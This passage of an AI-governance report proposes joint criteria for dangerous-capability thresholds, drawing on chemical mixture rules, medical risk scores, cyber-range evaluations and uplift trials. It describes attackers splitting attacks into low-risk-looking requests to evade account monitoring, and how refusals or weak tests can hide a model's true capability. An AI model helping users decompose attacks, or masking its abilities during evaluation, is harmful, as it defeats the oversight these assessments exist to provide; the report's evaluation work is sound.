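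These results suggest that the gap in the older results between isolated cyber tasks and complete attacks was temporary. For the strongest models, it has largely closed, at least on these ranges. The gap still matters for joint criteria, which mainly concern weaker models, and for domains where progress has been slower.

The ranges are also seriously limited for this purpose because all their steps belong to a single domain. The Last Ones begins after the attacker has gained access, so it includes no employee to deceive. Success there shows that a model can combine many cyber skills, but not that it can combine them with manipulation and an understanding of an industrial process.

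### A trial with human participants

When people direct the attack, an evaluator has to measure how much the model adds to their chances of success. Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind in the summer of 2025. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled a longer procedure in virology. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Neither group received instructions for the tasks.

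The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). But when the researchers broke the work into 22 smaller steps, the share of people who reached a given step was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. On the task with the largest difference, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the group without it.

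Experts and professional forecasters had expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to complete all three tasks. So few people did that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The completion result therefore doesn't show that the models were useless for the whole sequence. The lead at 21 steps is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because each task's steps were sequential, so a group that got ahead early would tend to stay ahead.

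The trial also illustrates how multiplying separate gains can overstate the combined gain. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success at a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Multiplying three such gains would give a nearly threefold increase, but the researchers' estimate for completing all three central tasks was only 1.3, which was also uncertain. One likely reason is that multiplying counts some gains twice. Participants had to succeed at one task before they could attempt a later one, so the later task's success rate already included the earlier gain.

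Even this trial was not fully end to end. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to complete the tasks as one continuous project. Participants also used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best. The result is better evidence of the difference between test scores and practical help than of what today's models could do.

Computer-based studies are cheaper but further from testing the whole process. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested biology novices on eight benchmarks. In its group of 47 participants with scientific or technical backgrounds, each person typically completed one task. This design can measure how much AI helps at one stage, but not whether the same person could complete every stage.

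### Which claims need an end-to-end evaluation

Scores on individual capabilities are most convincing when a developer wants to show that a model can't enable a particular harm. If the harm requires an ability that the model clearly lacks and attackers can't get elsewhere, the model can't enable it, however good the model is at everything else. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a bottleneck assessment.

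Its weakness is that experts may name the wrong bottleneck. At the plant, they might reasonably say that intruders need high cyber skill to defeat the defences, find that the model lacks it, and clear the model. But the fault tree also includes a route that works by deceiving an employee, and the only ability that every route requires is an understanding of the process. A bottleneck claim should come with a fault tree showing that every route requires the missing ability.

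Part scores can also justify caution. A developer can add safeguards or order more tests without first proving that a model can complete an attack. Moderate ability at every stage of a credible pathway may be reason enough. Waiting for a successful end-to-end test would mean acting only after the danger had become fairly clear.

A developer needs an end-to-end evaluation to claim that a model can carry out a whole attack, or that it raises a group's chance of success by a particular amount. The developer also needs one to argue that a model with all the necessary capabilities is still safe because it can't combine them. The results for open-weight models show that this can be true, but also that nobody could have established it from the isolated tasks. The Forum calls such a test a threat simulation, and its advantage is that it doesn't depend on the experts having found the right bottleneck.

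A model's failure in an end-to-end test supports a claim of safety only under the conditions of the test. The developer should state the token budget, the starting access and the amount of human help, then repeat the test with help at whichever stage stopped the model. For a pathway like the one at the plant, the test would also have to include a simulated employee and a simulated industrial process, and let participants use the model throughout. If that is too expensive, the developer can test the transitions between neighbouring stages, for example by giving the model the partial access that a deceived employee would provide and measuring how much further it can get with its limited cyber skill.

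## Adding fractions of each limit, as chemical safety does

Regulators of dangerous chemicals have long faced a similar joint-threshold problem. A factory can store several toxic substances in amounts slightly below their limits, and a worker can breathe several solvents that are each within their limits. One common solution, the fraction-sum rule, is to divide each quantity by its limit, add the results, and act when the sum reaches 1. A substance at 60 percent of its limit contributes 0.6, whatever that limit is, so very different substances can go into the same sum.

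### Two rules in use

The American version covers the air that employees breathe. Section 1910.1000(d)(2) of title 29 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) requires employers to calculate:

Eₘ = C₁/L₁ + C₂/L₂ + … + Cₙ/Lₙ

Each C is the concentration of one contaminant, each L is its exposure limit, and Eₘ must not exceed 1. The Code of Federal Regulations gives an example with three substances at 500, 45 and 40 parts per million, whose limits are 1,000, 200 and 200. The fractions are 0.500, 0.225 and 0.200, which add up to 0.925, so the exposure is acceptable. If the second substance rose to 65 parts per million, the sum would be 1.025 and the employer would be in breach, although that substance would still be below a third of its own limit.

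The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), known as Seveso III after an Italian town that suffered a chemical accident in 1976, uses the same idea for sites that store dangerous substances. The formula is in note 4 to Annex I:

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1

Here q is the quantity of a substance on the site and Q is its limit, which the directive calls the qualifying quantity. Each substance has a lower and an upper limit. Operators calculate the sum with the lower limits to find out whether the directive covers them, and with the upper limits to find out whether they are in its upper tier. The formula applies where no single substance has reached its limit, so it is a joint criterion in the strict sense.

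Operators leave out any substance present at 2 percent of its limit or less, as long as its location means it can't set off a major accident elsewhere on the site. A joint criterion for AI could also ignore tiny fractions, which might otherwise add up for a developer that tests many domains, but it would need a similar exception. The deception that the group at the industrial plant needs may be a small fraction of any published manipulation threshold, yet it gets the group past the defences.

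The sum only determines whether the directive applies, so a site with a sum of 2 isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as one with a sum of 1. The official *Questions & Answers: Seveso III Directive* (2018) says that once the directive applies, the operator's safety report must evaluate the true hazard and mention even the substances that the 2 percent rule excluded. The AI equivalent would be a rule that triggers a closer assessment of the combination.

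### Evidence that small exposures add up

The best-known demonstration is *Something from "nothing"*, by Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002). They tested eight chemicals that weakly mimic oestrogen, including bisphenol A and several parabens, on yeast cells modified to respond to the hormone. In the mixture, each chemical was well below both its no-observed-effect concentration and the concentration that produces 1 percent of the maximum effect. They set the proportions by potency so that no chemical would dominate. The mixture still had a substantial effect.

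Silva and colleagues also compared four ways of predicting the result. Two of them are the main theories in the field. Dose addition, also called concentration addition, treats the chemicals as stronger or weaker versions of the same substance, so that half an effective dose of one plus half an effective dose of another equals one effective dose. This is the assumption behind the fraction-sum rule. Independent action treats each chemical as having its own separate chance of producing the effect:

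combined effect = 1 − (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ)

Each e is the effect of one chemical alone. If every e is zero, so is the combined effect.

The two theories can give very different answers. Suppose that each of eight chemicals produces 1 percent of the maximum effect by itself. Independent action predicts a combined effect of 7.7 percent. Under dose addition, the mixture is equivalent to eight times the dose of one chemical. If the effect at first grows with the square of the dose and then levels off, that produces roughly 39 percent. (These numbers are an illustration and don't come from the experiment.)

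In the yeast, dose addition closely matched the observations, while independent action and simply adding up the separate effects both clearly underestimated them. The fourth method, which converts each chemical into an equivalent amount of a reference chemical, is a form of dose addition and also worked well. Seveso III uses this method for dioxins, counting some of the weakest at 0.0003 of their actual weight.

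Later work extended the result to animals. *Accurate Prediction of the Response of Freshwater Fish to a Mixture* (2005) reported that oestrogenic chemicals, at concentrations too low for any of them to have an effect alone, together produced an effect of more than 50 percent in living fish. Evans, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2012) tested up to 17 chemicals in *Additive Mixture Effects of Estrogenic Chemicals in Human Cell-Based Assays*. They describe growing evidence that dose addition predicts the effects of such mixtures well, although some studies found small deviations.

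Dose addition predicts well when the chemicals do the same thing in the same way, as these do. Independent action is the better theory when chemicals reach the same outcome by unrelated mechanisms. Neither is much use unless we know what each ingredient does. *Concentration Addition, Independent Action and Generalized Concentration Addition Models* reports an experiment on hormone-producing cells in which one ingredient of a mixture greatly increased progesterone, another reduced it, and ten others had no effect. Adding the twelve fractions as if all the ingredients acted in the same direction would make no sense.

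This research is good evidence that a safe amount of each ingredient can make an unsafe mixture. It doesn't show that moderate AI abilities add up in the same way, because one ability can't replace another. For example, a group that can't turn access into damage still can't do so if its messages become more persuasive. A fraction-sum rule for AI therefore needs a different justification.

### Adding only what leads to the same harm

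Under Seveso III, operators apply the formula separately for health, physical and environmental hazards, and the directive covers the site if any of the three sums reaches 1.

Chlorine, for example, is both toxic to people and dangerous to aquatic life, so it counts towards both the health sum and the environmental sum. Its lower limit is 10 tonnes. Suppose a site holds 5 tonnes of chlorine, 20 tonnes of other toxic substances with a limit of 50 tonnes, and 30 tonnes of other aquatic hazards with a limit of 100 tonnes. The health sum is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and the environmental sum is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, so the directive doesn't cover the site. A single sum of all three fractions would be 1.2.

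Chemical safety groups substances by the kind of accident they could contribute to, so a group can contain quite different substances. Explosives, flammable gases and oxidising liquids, for example, all count as physical hazards. A joint criterion for AI should likewise group abilities by harm pathway, not by how similar they seem. It should add cyber skill and deception together if one pathway uses both, but leave biology and AI research ability separate unless somebody has identified a pathway that needs them together. Adding across all of a developer's domains would flag any model that was halfway to two unrelated limits.

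One ability can count towards several sums, as chlorine does, and can have a different limit in each. For a substance with several hazards, the directive uses the lowest limit that applies within each group. Likewise, the cyber limit might be lower for attacks that begin with a deceived employee than for attacks on intact defences. Three sums are enough for Seveso, so a developer could probably group similar pathways instead of using a separate sum for each.

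Seveso also covers waste and other dangerous materials outside the EU's classification system, which the operator provisionally assigns to the most similar category. Similarly, a developer without a manipulation threshold would have to borrow another company's.

### The European debate about a mixture factor

An operator can add fractions because it knows what is on its site, but a company that sells a chemical usually doesn't know what else people will encounter alongside it. REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, focuses on individual substances, and some scientists want it to include a mixture assessment factor. Regulators would divide the acceptable exposure to each chemical by this factor to leave room for the others. With a factor of 4, for instance, four chemicals at their reduced limits would each be at a quarter of their original limit, and the fractions would add up to 1.

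Choosing the factor is difficult. *Addressing Chemical Mixtures* reports that case studies of real mixtures suggest values from 4 to 500, depending on the number of chemicals, their potencies and their proportions. In *European Researchers Urge Introduction of the Mixture Assessment Factor*, Rudén (2025) wrote to the European Commission on behalf of 250 scientists to support a factor. Cefic, the chemical industry's association, opposes it. Its *Avoid integrating MAF in REACH* (2025) argues that a blanket factor would force makers of products such as paints and fertilisers to reformulate them, add safety measures or carry out their own assessments, and that the EU should rely on existing regulation.

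The factor isn't part of EU law, and its prospects have worsened. The Commission abandoned its planned revision of REACH on 27 April 2026, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). It can still amend the law's annexes without the European Parliament. Lorusso (2026), in *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?*, thinks the factor is still worth watching because the Commission's environment department publicised new research in favour of it in August. In that research, each chemical would get a share of an acceptable total risk according to how much it contributes. The Commission has also asked its scientific advisers to update their 2011 opinion on mixtures, according to CosmeticOBS's *Assessment of chemical mixtures* (2026).

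For combinations within one model, an AI developer can test all the relevant abilities and add the fractions, as the site operator does for chemicals. Lowering every threshold by a fixed factor would be cruder, because it would also flag a model that was moderately good at one thing and useless at the rest. A fixed factor makes more sense for help that the developer can't measure, such as when attackers use another company's model for some stages of an attack.

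### Fractions for stages that multiply

A multi-stage attack doesn't fit either theory of mixtures. Dose addition requires interchangeable ingredients, and independent action has the same formula as an attack that succeeds if any one of several routes works. When every stage has to succeed, the model's contributions multiply. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a fraction-sum rule can still be exact if the developer defines the fractions correctly. The derivation below is original to this report.

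Suppose that a model multiplies the attackers' chance of success by u₁ at the first stage, u₂ at the second, and so on. The whole attack then becomes U times as likely to succeed, where:

U = u₁ × u₂ × … × uₖ

Suppose also that the developer considers an R-fold increase dangerous, and has set each domain's threshold at the point where that domain alone would produce one. The combination is dangerous when U is at least R. Taking the natural logarithm (ln) of both sides and dividing by ln(R) gives:

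ln(u₁)/ln(R) + ln(u₂)/ln(R) + … + ln(uₖ)/ln(R) ≥ 1

Each term is a fraction of a limit, equal to 0 when the model gives no help and 1 when the model reaches the domain's threshold. If R is 5 and the model doubles the chance of success at a stage, the fraction is ln(2)/ln(5) = 0.693/1.609 = 0.43. Two of these fractions add up to 0.86, which is below the combined limit of 1, and three add up to 1.29, which is above it. This agrees with the earlier calculation for the three-stage attack.

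The table compares this definition with two simpler ones that a developer might try first. All the figures are illustrations with R = 5.

| Definition of the fraction | Two doublings (4 times as likely) | Three doublings (8 times) | No help in five domains (no change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln(u)/ln(R) | 0.86 | 1.29 | 0 |
| u/R | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| (u − 1)/(R − 1) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 |

A useless model has an uplift of 1. Dividing that by the limit, as one would with a chemical, gives 0.2 in every domain, so five domains add up to 1 and trigger the rule. Counting only the gain above 1 fixes this but misses the eightfold increase.

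Expected harm is also a product, so the formula can include changes in the number of attempts and the harm per success. If a model doubles the chance of success at two stages and also leads twice as many people to try, the third doubling adds 0.43 and the sum reaches 1.29. A developer that includes these changes has to define R as an increase in expected harm.

### When the sum is exact

The formula is exact only if every stage is necessary. If the group at the plant had a small chance of breaking in unaided, the same three doublings would make the attack only 3.7 times as likely to succeed. With R = 5, the fractions would still add up to 1.29, so the rule would produce a false alarm. The developer can avoid this by calculating the overall increase from the fault tree and comparing it with R.

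Each uplift must also be measured among attackers who have reached that stage, or the sum will count some gains twice. This would probably happen with the estimates from the virology trial by Hong and colleagues, which are very uncertain. If R is 5, the gain at a typical task is a fraction of 0.21, so three such gains would add up to 0.63, but the gain for completing all three central tasks corresponds to a fraction of only 0.16.

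A stage that attackers often complete without help may have no threshold that a model could reach. In the malware study by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, experts started from a 25 percent chance of success without AI. Even a perfect model could multiply that by only 4, which is less than the fivefold increase set as the threshold, so the stage's fraction could never exceed 0.86. The developer can still calculate ln(u)/ln(R), but can't claim that it measures the distance to a threshold that a model could cross.

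The thresholds must also represent the same degree of danger. Suppose a company's manipulation threshold corresponds to a threefold increase in the chance of success and its cyber threshold to a tenfold increase. If the company divides the logarithm of each ability's increase by the logarithm of that domain's limit, a sum of 1 could mean any increase between threefold and tenfold, depending on which ability contributes more. Real frameworks probably have this problem, because companies wrote their thresholds domain by domain, without a common scale. A company can fix it by choosing one R for the pathway and using it for every ability in the sum.

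The formula describes one kind of attacker, so the developer should calculate a separate sum for each kind. It also can't separate the effects of two abilities on the same stage, so the developer has to enter their joint effect as one term.

### Why raw benchmark scores don't work

Chemical safety rules can divide the weight of each substance by its limit because weight has a true zero, and because ten tonnes of a substance is twice as much as five. Test scores have neither property, so dividing each benchmark score by the score at the threshold does not give a meaningful fraction, even though it would be much easier.

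Suppose that three domains each use a multiple-choice test with four options per question and a threshold of 60 percent. A program that picked answers at random would score about 25 percent on each test. Each score would be about 0.42 of the threshold, and the three fractions would add up to 1.25, so the program would meet the joint criterion by guessing.

The cyber ranges show a less obvious problem, which is that most of the rise in the models' scores came before any visible change in their chance of completing the attack. Anterola and colleagues list the average number of steps that successive models completed in the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps (with a smaller token budget), Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 11 and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. These are 0.05, 0.34 and 0.5 of the 32 steps, but none of the three models ever completed the attack. GPT-5.5 averaged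 22 steps and completed it in 2 of 10 attempts.

The same score also doesn't always mean the same ability. Anterola and colleagues list Mythos Preview with the same average as GPT-5.5 but with 6 completions in 10 attempts. This probably exaggerates the difference, because Mythos Preview's average comes from an earlier, weaker version. Even a model with no completions might help a person directing the attack if it completes half the steps.

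Some thresholds have no meaningful fractions. Anterola and colleagues propose that the lowest threshold for cyber capability be a rate of complete attacks on this range that is statistically distinguishable from zero, with a fixed token budget and a number of trials chosen in advance. A model either meets this condition or doesn't, so calling one that averages 16 steps "halfway there" would bring back the step score that the threshold was designed to avoid.

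Using raw scores can also miss a dangerous model. Suppose the threshold on each of three tests is 80 percent and a model scores 20 percent on all of them. The fractions add up to 0.75, which is below the limit of 1. But if the easiest fifth of each test covers exactly what novices lack, the model could double their chance of success at each of the three stages, making the attack eight times as likely to succeed.

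The developer therefore has to convert each score into uplift before taking logarithms. The experts in the malware study did this, and their multipliers of 1.6 to 2.6 for the most capable model give a fraction between 0.29 and 0.59. Three stages with the same uncertainty would add up to anything from 0.88 to 1.78. If the developer published the estimated uplift at each stage and not only the sum, outsiders could see the experts' disagreement and check which estimate decided the result.

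## Requiring several conditions, counting them or scoring them

A fraction-sum rule needs an estimate of uplift at every stage of an attack, and few developers have these estimates. Some other rules need only a pass or fail on each test. Doctors use several rules of this kind, and there is evidence about how well they work.

### Requiring every condition

A conjunction applies only when a model meets every condition on a list. OpenAI used one in February 2026 to decide how to treat GPT-5.3-Codex, the coding model in the dispute over its autonomy clause. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company studied past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm, found that each had required the same three skills, and then chose a test for each skill.

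| Skill | Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding advanced exploits that are useful in real operations | Professional-level hacking puzzles | About the same as its successor | About the same as its predecessor |
| Working consistently enough to scale up damage or avoid discovery | CVE-Bench, which uses flaws in real web applications | 87 percent | 90 percent |
| Automating an attack from start to finish | Cyber Range, a set of emulated networks | 53 percent | 80 percent |

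GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. OpenAI attributed GPT-5.2-Codex's failure to a lack of operational consistency, but this explanation is hard to check because the system card doesn't give the pass marks. On the consistency test, the two models were only three percentage points apart, which is about three successes in 102 attempts (34 challenges, run three times each).

OpenAI called excelling on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability, because each test leaves out something important. The puzzles test isolated skills along pre-scripted paths, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and Cyber Range doesn't represent a hardened target with defenders who might interrupt the attack. The model also solved none of the challenges in a separate set of multi-stage scenarios from Irregular, which was some evidence against a High rating. OpenAI still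 treated the model as High because the company could no longer rule out that capability.

OpenAI therefore has grounds to rule out High capability if a model fails any of the three tests, and loses those grounds only if the model passes all three. This makes sense when a harm requires every skill on the list.

OpenAI's three conditions all concern cyber, but a joint criterion could have the same form. For the industrial plant, the conditions would be limited cyber skill, deception and an understanding of the process. This list would be hard to justify. OpenAI could study real incidents, but nobody has case histories of catastrophes in which attackers combined an AI model's help across several domains, so the conditions would have to come from a fault tree.

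The main weakness of a conjunction is that a dangerous model escapes the rule if even one test misses a skill. If each of three tests has an independent 10 percent chance of failing a model that has the skill, a model with all three skills has a 27 percent chance of escaping. Requiring only two passes out of three would cut that chance to under 3 percent, but it would also flag most models that lack just one of the skills. If each test has a 10 percent chance of passing a model without the skill, the looser rule would flag 83 percent of these models, compared with 8 percent under the conjunction.

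Tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI still used all three for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, when the pass rate on Cyber Range reached 93 percent. By July, it no longer listed Cyber Range among its tests for High capability, and in September it retired the other two because they had become saturated. This mattered little for OpenAI's leading models, which were already past the High threshold, but a joint criterion mainly concerns weaker models, and the old tests may still distinguish between those.

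### Counting conditions

Doctors diagnose metabolic syndrome, a cluster of risk factors for heart disease and diabetes, when a patient has at least three of five conditions: a large waist, high triglycerides (a type of fat in the blood), low HDL cholesterol, blood pressure of at least 130 systolic or 85 diastolic, and fasting glucose of at least 100 mg/dL. Alberti, Eckel and colleagues set out this shared definition on behalf of several medical organisations in *Harmonizing the Metabolic Syndrome* (2009).

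OpenAI reasons similarly within biology. It gives models four tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, each with an indicative threshold based on how well experts do. GPT-6 Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat the model as High. OpenAI also considers other evidence, such as red-teaming and earlier laboratory studies.

The count depended on how OpenAI handled refusals. On one test with a threshold of 80 percent, Astra scored 63 percent but had refused many of the questions. OpenAI counts refusals as successes so that safety training doesn't hide ability, which raised the score to 90 percent. Without this adjustment, Astra would have passed only two of the four tests. Alberti and colleagues treat medication similarly. A patient who takes drugs for high blood pressure can meet the blood pressure condition even if the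 drugs have lowered the reading. A joint criterion for AI should also specify how to count refusals, or a developer could lower the number of tests passed by training a model to refuse the questions.

Critics of metabolic syndrome object that the count adds little to the measurements behind it. *Circulatory Syndrome* recounts that the American Diabetes Association discouraged use of the term because of its modest consistency and limited clinical use. People with the syndrome have about twice the usual risk of cardiovascular disease, but Alberti and colleagues acknowledge that it is "not an absolute risk indicator", since it leaves out important factors such as age and smoking. *"The metabolic syndrome... is dead": These reports are an exaggeration* defends the concept but treats as unresolved whether the syndrome predicts disease better than its components do.

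Menotti and Puddu (2025), in *Metabolic Syndrome and Outcome Predictions*, tested this with data on 25,271 Italian men, 412 of whom died of major cardiovascular disease during about seven years of follow-up. The original measurements predicted these deaths better than a yes-or-no diagnosis. Age, smoking, blood pressure and total cholesterol predicted them better still, although only blood pressure counts towards the syndrome. The study used an older definition that requires obesity plus two other conditions, so it doesn't directly test the rule that requires any three of five conditions. But that rule also ignores how far a patient is past each limit.

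In the same data, 72 percent of the men met the blood pressure condition. When nearly everyone meets one of the five conditions, requiring three of five is close to requiring two of the other four. This could easily happen with AI if the list included a capability such as basic coding skill, which most current models have.

Counting also treats the conditions as interchangeable. Suppose a developer flags any model with moderate ability in at least three of five areas: cyber, deception, industrial processes, biology and AI research. There are 16 combinations that meet this rule. *Cardiovascular risk assessment methods yield unequal risk predictions* gives the same number for metabolic syndrome, which is also diagnosed when at least three of five criteria are met. Only four of the developer's 16 combinations include all three abilities that the novices at the plant need. The other 12 would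 be false alarms unless they enabled harm by some other pathway.

Making one condition obligatory would help. The World Health Organization's 1998 definition of metabolic syndrome required evidence of insulin resistance, and the International Diabetes Federation's 2005 definition required a large waist. The organisations dropped the obligatory condition when they agreed on a common rule, but it suits the plant, where every route requires an understanding of the process. Requiring that understanding would cut the 16 combinations to 11.

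Choosing how many conditions to require is harder for AI than for medicine. Doctors can compare how many conditions patients met with what later happened to them, and the defence of the syndrome cites a meta-analysis of 951,083 people. Developers have no record of which models contributed to catastrophes, so they can't use outcomes to show that requiring three conditions is better than requiring two or four.

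### Adding points, with an override

A points score keeps some of the information that a count discards. British hospitals use one called NEWS2 (the second version of the National Early Warning Score) to detect when patients are getting worse. The bands below come from the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), and the patient in the last column is invented.

| Vital sign | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | Example patient |
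|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more | 22 (2 points) |
| Oxygen saturation, usual scale (%) | 96 or more | 94–95 | 92–93 | 91 or less | 95 (1 point) |
| Extra oxygen | No | – | Yes | – | No (0 points) |
| Systolic blood pressure | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, 220 or more | 108 (1 point) |
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50, 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less, 131 or more | 98 (1 point) |
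| Consciousness | Alert | – | – | Newly confused or less responsive | Alert (0 points) |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0, 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less | 38.4 (1 point) |

A patient can have a total score of 6 without any extreme reading. The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) classes a total of 5 or 6 as medium risk, which calls for an urgent response, and 7 or more as high risk, which may call for an emergency one. A total of 4 or less normally means low risk, but 3 points for any single vital sign triggers an urgent review on the ward. So a patient whose only abnormality is a pulse of 135 gets this review, but one who has 3 points from three mild abnormalities doesn't.

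The response grows with the score. The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) specifies that staff check a patient at least every 12 hours at 0 points, every 4 to 6 hours at 1 to 4 points, and every hour at 5 or more. A joint criterion could work the same way, with more testing at a low total and safeguards at a higher one.

The evidence supports adding the points up. A scoping review by Adapt Research found that scores of this kind predict deaths well, especially within 24 hours, and seem to outperform rules that react to individual signs. In *A Comparison of the Ability of the Physiologic Components of Medical Emergency Team Criteria...*, Smith, Prytherch and colleagues compared such rules with a NEWS total of 7 or more. Some of those rules caught more of the patients who later had serious problems, but all of them produced more false alarms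 and would have created more work.

The override for a single extreme value is more doubtful. In *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important...*, Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues examined the risk over the next 24 hours for patients with totals of 3, 4 and 5, with and without a single extreme value. They concluded that a patient's total matters more than one extreme reading. Early warning scores help only if somebody responds in time, and Adapt Research warns that there is little high-quality evidence about their net benefit, although studies have linked them to fewer cardiac arrests and deaths in hospital.

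A developer could score an AI model by awarding one point for each full 1.4-fold increase in attackers' chance of success at a stage. A doubling would earn 2 points, since 1.4 × 1.4 is 1.96. If the trigger were 5 points, which corresponds to a combined 5.4-fold increase, a model that doubled the chance at three stages would meet it with 6 points, while one that did so at two stages would have only 4. This is a coarse version of the fraction-sum rule, but it is easier to apply because an expert only has to choose a band for each stage.

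The existing capability thresholds would serve as the override. A developer should keep them regardless of the hospital evidence, because a model that is extremely good at one thing may enable harms unrelated to the pathway being scored.

Adding up points works less well when one factor can settle the outcome by itself, as when a patient with a normal pulse is in danger because of serious trouble breathing. In an attack, that factor can be a stage the group can't get past. If the group can't turn access into damage and the model can't help with that, points for deception and cyber skill don't make damage more likely. The developer would have to combine the score with a minimum condition for that stage.

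NEWS2 also has a second oxygen scale, for patients with a type of respiratory failure that makes a lower saturation appropriate. A reading of 90 percent scores 3 points on the usual scale and none on the second. Similarly, a model's help might score several points when given to novices and none when given to experts, so each kind of attacker would need a separate scale.

The developers of the original score used 198,755 sets of observations from 35,585 hospital admissions, and researchers can find out within a day whether a patient with a given score got worse. AI developers can't observe outcomes like this, but they could use end-to-end evaluations instead. If models with 6 points usually completed a simulated attack and models with 3 points never did, the score would have some empirical support, though only for that simulation.

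### Estimating total risk

Doctors used to manage high blood pressure and high cholesterol largely as separate conditions, each with its own cut-off. By 2005, epidemiologists were arguing that treatment should depend on a patient's estimated overall risk, because risk factors interact and neither reading means much on its own.

Two invented patients of the same age would each have a 4 percent risk of a heart attack or stroke over ten years if all their measurements were ideal. The first has one very high reading, which multiplies the risk by 2.5, to 10 percent. The second has four slightly raised readings, each of which multiplies the risk by 1.4, to a total of about 15 percent (4 × 1.4⁴). Using a separate cut-off for each measurement could lead a doctor to treat the first patient and reassure the second, whose risk is higher.

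Current guidance follows this reasoning. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommended in 2023 that doctors offer a statin to people whose estimated ten-year risk is at least 10 percent. A threshold for total risk can be used alongside separate limits. British guidelines from the mid-2000s also recommended prevention for anyone with a blood pressure of at least 160 over 100, whatever their other readings.

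The same epidemiologists pointed out that moderate reductions in several risk factors can achieve more than a large reduction in one. The same is true of safeguards. If a model doubles novices' chance of success at each of the three stages, their overall chance rises eightfold. Blocking the model's help at one stage would reduce that to a fourfold increase. Partial safeguards that cut the help at every stage from a doubling to a 1.5-fold increase would reduce it to about 3.4-fold.

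An AI version of total risk is the expected harm from a whole pathway. The next table shows what is lost by using simpler rules instead. It uses four invented models and treats a fivefold increase in the chance of success as dangerous.

| Model | Increase at each of three stages | Increase for the whole attack | All three stages at least doubled? | At least two stages doubled? | At least 5 points? |
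|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2 | 8 times | Yes | Yes | Yes (6) |
| B | 1.9, 1.9, 1.9 | 6.9 times | No | No | No (3) |
| C | 4, 4, 1 | 16 times | No | Yes | Yes (8) |
| D | 2, 2, 1 | 4 times | No | Yes | No (4) |

The conjunction misses B and C, even though C is the most dangerous of the four. C gives no help at the last stage, but the attackers already have some chance of completing that stage without help. The count catches C but misses B and gives a false alarm for D. The points score misclassifies only B, whose help at every stage falls just short of earning the second point.

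Total risk classifies all four correctly, but only because the table assumes that the developer knows the exact increases. Nobody could reliably distinguish a 1.9-fold increase from a doubling in practice. Cardiologists estimate such multipliers by following thousands of people for years and recording who falls ill. Even so, *Cardiovascular risk assessment methods yield unequal risk predictions* reports that established methods give different predictions for the same patients. For AI, the multipliers come mostly from expert opinion and the catastrophes haven't happened, so an estimate of total risk can look much more precise than it is.

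A reasonable compromise is to use points as the rule and publish the estimated total risk beside them. When the two lead to different conclusions, as they do for model B, the developer has a reason to examine the model more closely.

### Asking experts to judge the combination

All of these rules require somebody to list the relevant abilities in advance. American rules on government secrets take a different approach, called classification by compilation. Under Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, officials may classify a collection of individually unclassified facts if together they reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the standard for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. For example, a list of delivery dates and a list of road closures might each be harmless, but together they could show when a weapons convoy travels.

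A review panel could apply a similar test to an AI model. It would ask whether abilities that are each below their threshold together create a pathway to harms as severe as those the framework is meant to prevent, and whether the separate assessments have already covered that pathway. The panel could then catch a combination that nobody had thought of when writing the rules.

Critics of compilation object that the test is open-ended. Almost any fact could become sensitive when combined with another, and officials can rarely explain the connection in public without revealing the secret. An AI panel would have the same problem. It could imagine a harmful use for any set of moderate abilities if it was cautious, or dismiss every such use as far-fetched if it was under pressure to release a model, and either decision would be hard to challenge.

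OpenAI faces a related problem in monitoring its users. Its GPT-5.3-Codex system card lists an under-studied risk called "mosaic decomposition", in which people might split a complex attack into many small requests that each look low-risk. The company tracks risk over time for each account, so its reviewers can judge a sequence of actual requests, whereas a panel that assesses a model before release has only hypothetical ones.

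Judgement also matters when a developer has written conditions. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyber if it meets either of two conditions, and OpenAI relied partly on expert-led assessments when it decided that GPT-6 Astra qualified. The experts set the model to work on a hardened browser and an operating system, and OpenAI didn't allow them to give it ideas or steer its research. They judged performance they had observed, which is much stronger evidence than a list of separate scores.

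Developers could make a panel's judgement less open-ended by requiring it to write down the pathway, the abilities each stage needs and the kind of attacker it has in mind. The panel could also predict, before an end-to-end evaluation, which stages the model will complete. A record of these predictions would give the panel at least some of the feedback that doctors get when they soon find out whether a patient they were worried about got worse.

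## Setting the trigger level and defending it

A developer that has chosen a type of rule still has to decide how much combined ability should trigger it. If the level is too high, the rule will miss dangerous models, and if it is too low, the developer will waste effort on harmless ones. The developer must also be ready to answer people who think a joint criterion is unnecessary or unworkable.

### Two rules applied to four models

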